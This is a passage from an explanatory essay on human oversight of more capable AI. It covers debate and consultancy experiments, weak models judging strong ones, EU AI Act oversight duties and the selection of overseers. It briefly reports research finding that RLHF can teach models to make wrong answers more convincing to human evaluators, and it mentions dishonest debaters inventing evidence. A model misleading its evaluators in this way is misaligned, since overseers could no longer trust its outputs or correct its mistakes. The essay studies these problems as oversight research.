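The fall among people with lower self-ratings could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept the AI's advice. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% over the experiment when the AI always advised, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues think abstention helps by reducing the effort of weighing advice, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the increase.

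The advice in this experiment was always sound and the AI abstained at random, so the results show how people feel about abstention, but not whether it makes them follow fewer wrong answers. If self-rated experts become more willing to accept advice from a system that still makes mistakes, they could follow more of those mistakes.

The split was also between people who felt they were experts and people who didn't. People's initial accuracy didn't predict how they responded to abstention, so the result doesn't show that more and less able users respond differently.

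### Motivation, knowledge and ability

Some remedies change the user's incentives rather than the AI's answers. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy made them consult and follow a usually wrong AI system less often, and made their answers more accurate. Paid participants also said "I don't know" slightly more often, but still far less often than people without access to the AI. In Shaw and Nave's study, rewards and feedback similarly led participants to overrule more wrong advice.

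Teaching people about AI may help a little. Chen and colleagues showed people videos under five minutes long that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their follow-up study of 604 people, the machine video, which explained how models generate text, made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. That should help with careless errors, but not with consistent ones. Everyone in that group saw the video, so the finding doesn't show whether people who knew less about AI beforehand gained more from it.

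Evidence about education and reasoning ability is scarcer still. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and two tested people with experience of the subject or of AI. About 86% of Buçinca's participants had a college degree or were studying for one, which leaves too few others for a useful comparison. Bo and colleagues recorded how often people used chatbots and found that frequent users rated the advice more highly but didn't follow it more. This finding is about who relies on AI and doesn't show who benefits from a remedy.

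Without direct evidence, the best way to judge who each remedy would help is to look at what the user has to do. Finding a hidden assumption or finishing a calculation takes reasoning, so people who reason well may benefit more from those steps. Opening a link and reading a date on an official website takes much less reasoning. For people who can't check an AI system's reasoning, a link to a page that plainly states the answer will probably help more than a prompt to think harder, though an experiment with a proper reasoning test could prove that wrong.

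## Can people oversee AI systems that know more than they do?

People can catch some of the mistakes of AI systems that know more than they do, especially when they watch two systems argue opposite sides. But these debates seem to have helped less in recent experiments than in the best-known one, and there is little evidence about systems that reason far better than any person.

People with high test scores can have this problem too. The engineer at the town meeting can check a professor's corrosion calculation, but an AI system might model the cables with mathematics that the engineer never learned. The engineer would then face Goldman's novice problem, just as the other residents do. A weak judge is a person or model that must assess the output of a more capable system, so even a brilliant engineer can be one. When ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures in geometric analysis,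 almost everyone was a weak judge of its proofs.

This suggests that the gap between the judge and the system matters, rather than the judge's rank among people. In the earlier invented example, an impressive manner added 15.5 points of persuasion among lower scorers and 11 among higher scorers, because fewer of the lower scorers could follow the argument. Suppose a much more capable speaker makes an argument that 99% of lower scorers and 95% of higher scorers can't follow. An impressive manner then adds about 19.9 points among lower scorers and 19.3 among higher scorers. Both groups rely on manner more than before, and the difference between them shrinks from 4.5 points to about 0.6.

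That is an inference from studies of people judging other people, and it needs a direct test. Researchers could measure people's reasoning ability, show them answers from systems of several strengths, and randomly vary how expert the answers sound. If the gap between the person's ability and the system's matters most, high scorers judging a very strong system should rely on how expert it sounds about as much as low scorers judging a moderately strong one. If the person's rank among other people matters more, high scorers should rely on it less, whatever the system's strength.

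The gap also matters less when an answer is easier to check than to find. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a finished one.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the supervision of systems that outperform their supervisors. In an encouraging early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who worked on difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done without it.

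Developers also train models on people's judgments, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to evaluators.

### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. They hoped a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument could still recognise it once an opponent as capable as the one making the argument pointed it out. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the honest side should tend to win.

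Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran the best-known test. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Each debate went as follows:

1. The researchers gave two copies of a model the story, a question and two possible answers. One copy had to defend the right answer and the other the wrong one.
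2. Both copies wrote an opening argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They could quote the story, and a tool marked which quotes were genuine.
3. Each copy read the other's argument and replied to it, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge read the whole exchange, chose an answer and stated a level of confidence.

For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, a set-up that researchers call consultancy. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time, and the judge didn't know when.

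| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% right | 78% right | 88% right |
| Language models | 48% right | 54% right | 76% right |

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing. When AI models acted as judges, making debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts, whereas making a lone adviser more persuasive reduced accuracy. This is a good reason to prefer debate, since AI systems are likely to become more persuasive even if nobody intends it.

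But these judges lacked information rather than ability, since anyone who could read the story would have found the questions fairly easy. The judges could also rely on genuine quotes from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without such quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. They also trained 30 people as judges and kept only the 21 who did best on measures such as agreement with other judges and the quality of their explanations, so the 88% applies to selected judges rather than the general public.

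Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, with language models as the only judges. Debate again led to better verdicts than a single adviser did. When the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, debate usually also beat having the judge answer alone. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. The weakest judge, a small model called Gemma 7B, did better without the debate.

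Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use AI. On the questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A lone adviser convinced the judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong answers, but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

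Those two effects can almost cancel out, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge accepts a lone adviser's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 85% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, the judge scores 77% without the opponent and 78% with one. Someone who only wants answers would do better to copy the adviser every time, which scores 84%. But an overseer wants to find the system's mistakes, and the judge catches 40% of them with the opponent, compared with 10% without.

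### Did the gains hold?

Two later experiments with human judges found smaller benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. The judges were helped either by a debate between copies of GPT-4o or by a single copy acting as an adviser, all with access to relevant sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

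Most of debate's advantage over the single adviser came from people with mainstream views, who finished 15 points more accurate with debate. Sceptics finished 5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. People were also better calibrated after a debate, with a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23, compared with 0.34 after a single adviser. Saying 50% every time would score 0.25.

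The single adviser was wrong about half the time by design, which makes it easy to beat. The results for each combination of first answer and advice allow a fairer comparison:

| Person's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

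When the adviser disagreed with them, people gave up 75% of their wrong answers but only 51% of their right ones, so they weren't simply following it. They still ended up no more accurate, because they had started with more right answers than wrong ones.

Altogether, they finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If q is the share of claims on which the adviser is right, and people respond as they did in the experiment, then

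final accuracy = q × 84% + (1 − q) × 37%

By this formula, a single adviser would match debate's 70% if it were right about 70% of the time, and an adviser that was right 90% of the time would beat it, at 79%. Debate is therefore most useful when people have no good reason to think that an adviser is usually right or honest. (The calculation is rough, partly because a model's natural mistakes may be more convincing than the ones researchers assign to it.)

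The newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used much stronger debaters. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and neither side had privileged access to sources. In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

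The 16-point rise probably overstates the benefit. The researchers recruited everyone through the same website under the same rules, and the other four groups all started at 50% to 52%, so the debate group's 41% was probably at least partly bad luck. People who guess badly once tend to do better the next time, even if they learn nothing. The percentages also imply that the debate group had only 92 people, and with so few, a final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing.

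Two other groups also read a debate about the question they had to answer, then went on to a group discussion. Across all three groups, which had about 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. This estimate is more believable, and with that many people a final score of 59% is very unlikely to be chance. So debate probably helps, but by closer to 10 points than the 28 in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

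The gains may have been smaller for several reasons. Khan and colleagues used trained judges, verified quotes, and questions that the hidden text clearly answered, while the later studies recruited ordinary people online. We can't tell which difference mattered most. None of the three studies tested the judges' reasoning ability, so they don't show whether debate helps some people more than others.

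### When the judge is a weaker model

People can't read everything that AI systems produce, so developers want weaker models to do much of the judging. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, this worked less reliably. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

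These models had less to gain, since most of them already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this idea, but the human judges' results fit it less well, because the humans were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 than any of the models were and still benefited.

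*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes more direct evidence about the skill gap between overseers and the systems they oversee. Joshua Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four games, including debate and the party game Mafia. For a given skill gap, debate had the highest success rate. But in all four games, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. This supports the view that the gap matters, although it doesn't show that human oversight would decline in the same way.

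### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for ranking job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Under the current wording, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

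These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the act to delay them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late, and most are still unfinished.

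Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, and it may not achieve much by itself. Overseers who know they rely on a system too much, but can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, can only trust all of them less, including the correct ones. A blanket warning has the same drawback.

Rahman and colleagues' figures suggest that human review could make an accurate AI system's decisions worse. If their participants were reviewing the system's verdicts, they would correct 37% of its errors and overturn 16% of its right answers. Such review would reduce errors only if the system were right less than about 70% of the time. If the system were right 90% of the time, review would raise the share of wrong decisions from 10% to 21%.

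Real reviewers may do better than this. They often know the field, and they may overrule a reliable system less often than people overruled an adviser that was wrong half the time. Bowman and colleagues' participants did better with a model's help than they or the model did alone, so people can improve on a system's judgment. An organisation shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do, but it can find out by comparing the error rates of the system alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together.

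Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A second reviewer helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each catches 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 64%, but if they always miss the same errors, they still catch only 40%. A second reviewer can also add false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs, and these mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag 19%.

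### Choosing and supporting overseers

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, many firms assume that an organisational chart is enough. A chart can show who has authority over a system, but not whether they can spot its mistakes.

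Some evidence supports choosing the most intelligent people available as overseers. Higher scorers in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and Khan and colleagues found that more capable models were better judges of debates.

But intelligence alone is a poor basis for choosing overseers. In Shaw and Nave's data, even high scorers' accuracy depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right, and trust in AI mattered more than intelligence. Knowledge of the subject can also matter more than ability, as it did for the schoolchildren who read about soccer. If the advantage of a high score depends on the gap between overseer and system, it will shrink as systems improve.

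A better way to test overseers is to have them do the job. An organisation can plant known errors among a system's outputs and record how many each candidate catches, and how many correct outputs each one rejects. Khan and colleagues similarly selected judges by their performance on the task instead of a general test. Planted errors are only a partial guide, because someone has to know about an error to plant it, and the most important mistakes may be ones that nobody in the organisation would recognise.

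Several people who judge separately may also do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups after the debate, giving more weight to confident votes, 65% of the groups' answers were correct. Discussion did not improve accuracy in the groups that talked, where 63% of individual answers were correct beforehand and 62% afterward.

A panel of different kinds of judges may be better than a panel of similar ones. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss the answers. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges gave in about twice as often when they were right (17%) as when they were wrong (9%). In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave in more often when they were wrong (28%) than when they were right (11%). The mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the difference may not be due entirely to the models, and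 people may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about choosing every overseer with the same test.

Overseers should also be able to refer cases they are unsure about. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges of written debates were at least 75% confident in about two thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right. In Carro and colleagues' study, 74% of the verdicts people gave with that much confidence after reading a debate were right. An organisation could send the less certain cases to a specialist or look for more evidence. This requires time, money and managers who don't treat every referral as a failure.

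In both studies, seeing opposing arguments seems to have helped more than a warning to be careful would have. An ordinary reviewer can come closest to this by having a second system generate arguments against the first one's recommendation, with links to its evidence. The reviewer would still need to open the links, because the second system can be wrong too.

### Should people hand decisions to more capable AI?

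In November 2026, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should eventually stop making some decisions themselves. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic expect people to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think people should do so in many cases. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI.

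Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed. They warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Amodei, who co-wrote the original proposal for debate, rejected the account of his views. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He also distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The Straits Times notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks.

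Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is useful because people who don't understand how a self-driving car works can still judge it by counting its crashes. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better. People can't score a government in a comparable way, because they disagree about what it should achieve. A more capable AI system might predict the effects of a tax better than any economist, but its predictions wouldn't settle who should pay it.

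Governing is harder to distinguish from completing a task in ordinary cases. Software that ranks job applicants completes a task for the employer, but it also helps decide whether the applicants get work. From December 2027, European law will require that a person be able to overrule such software.
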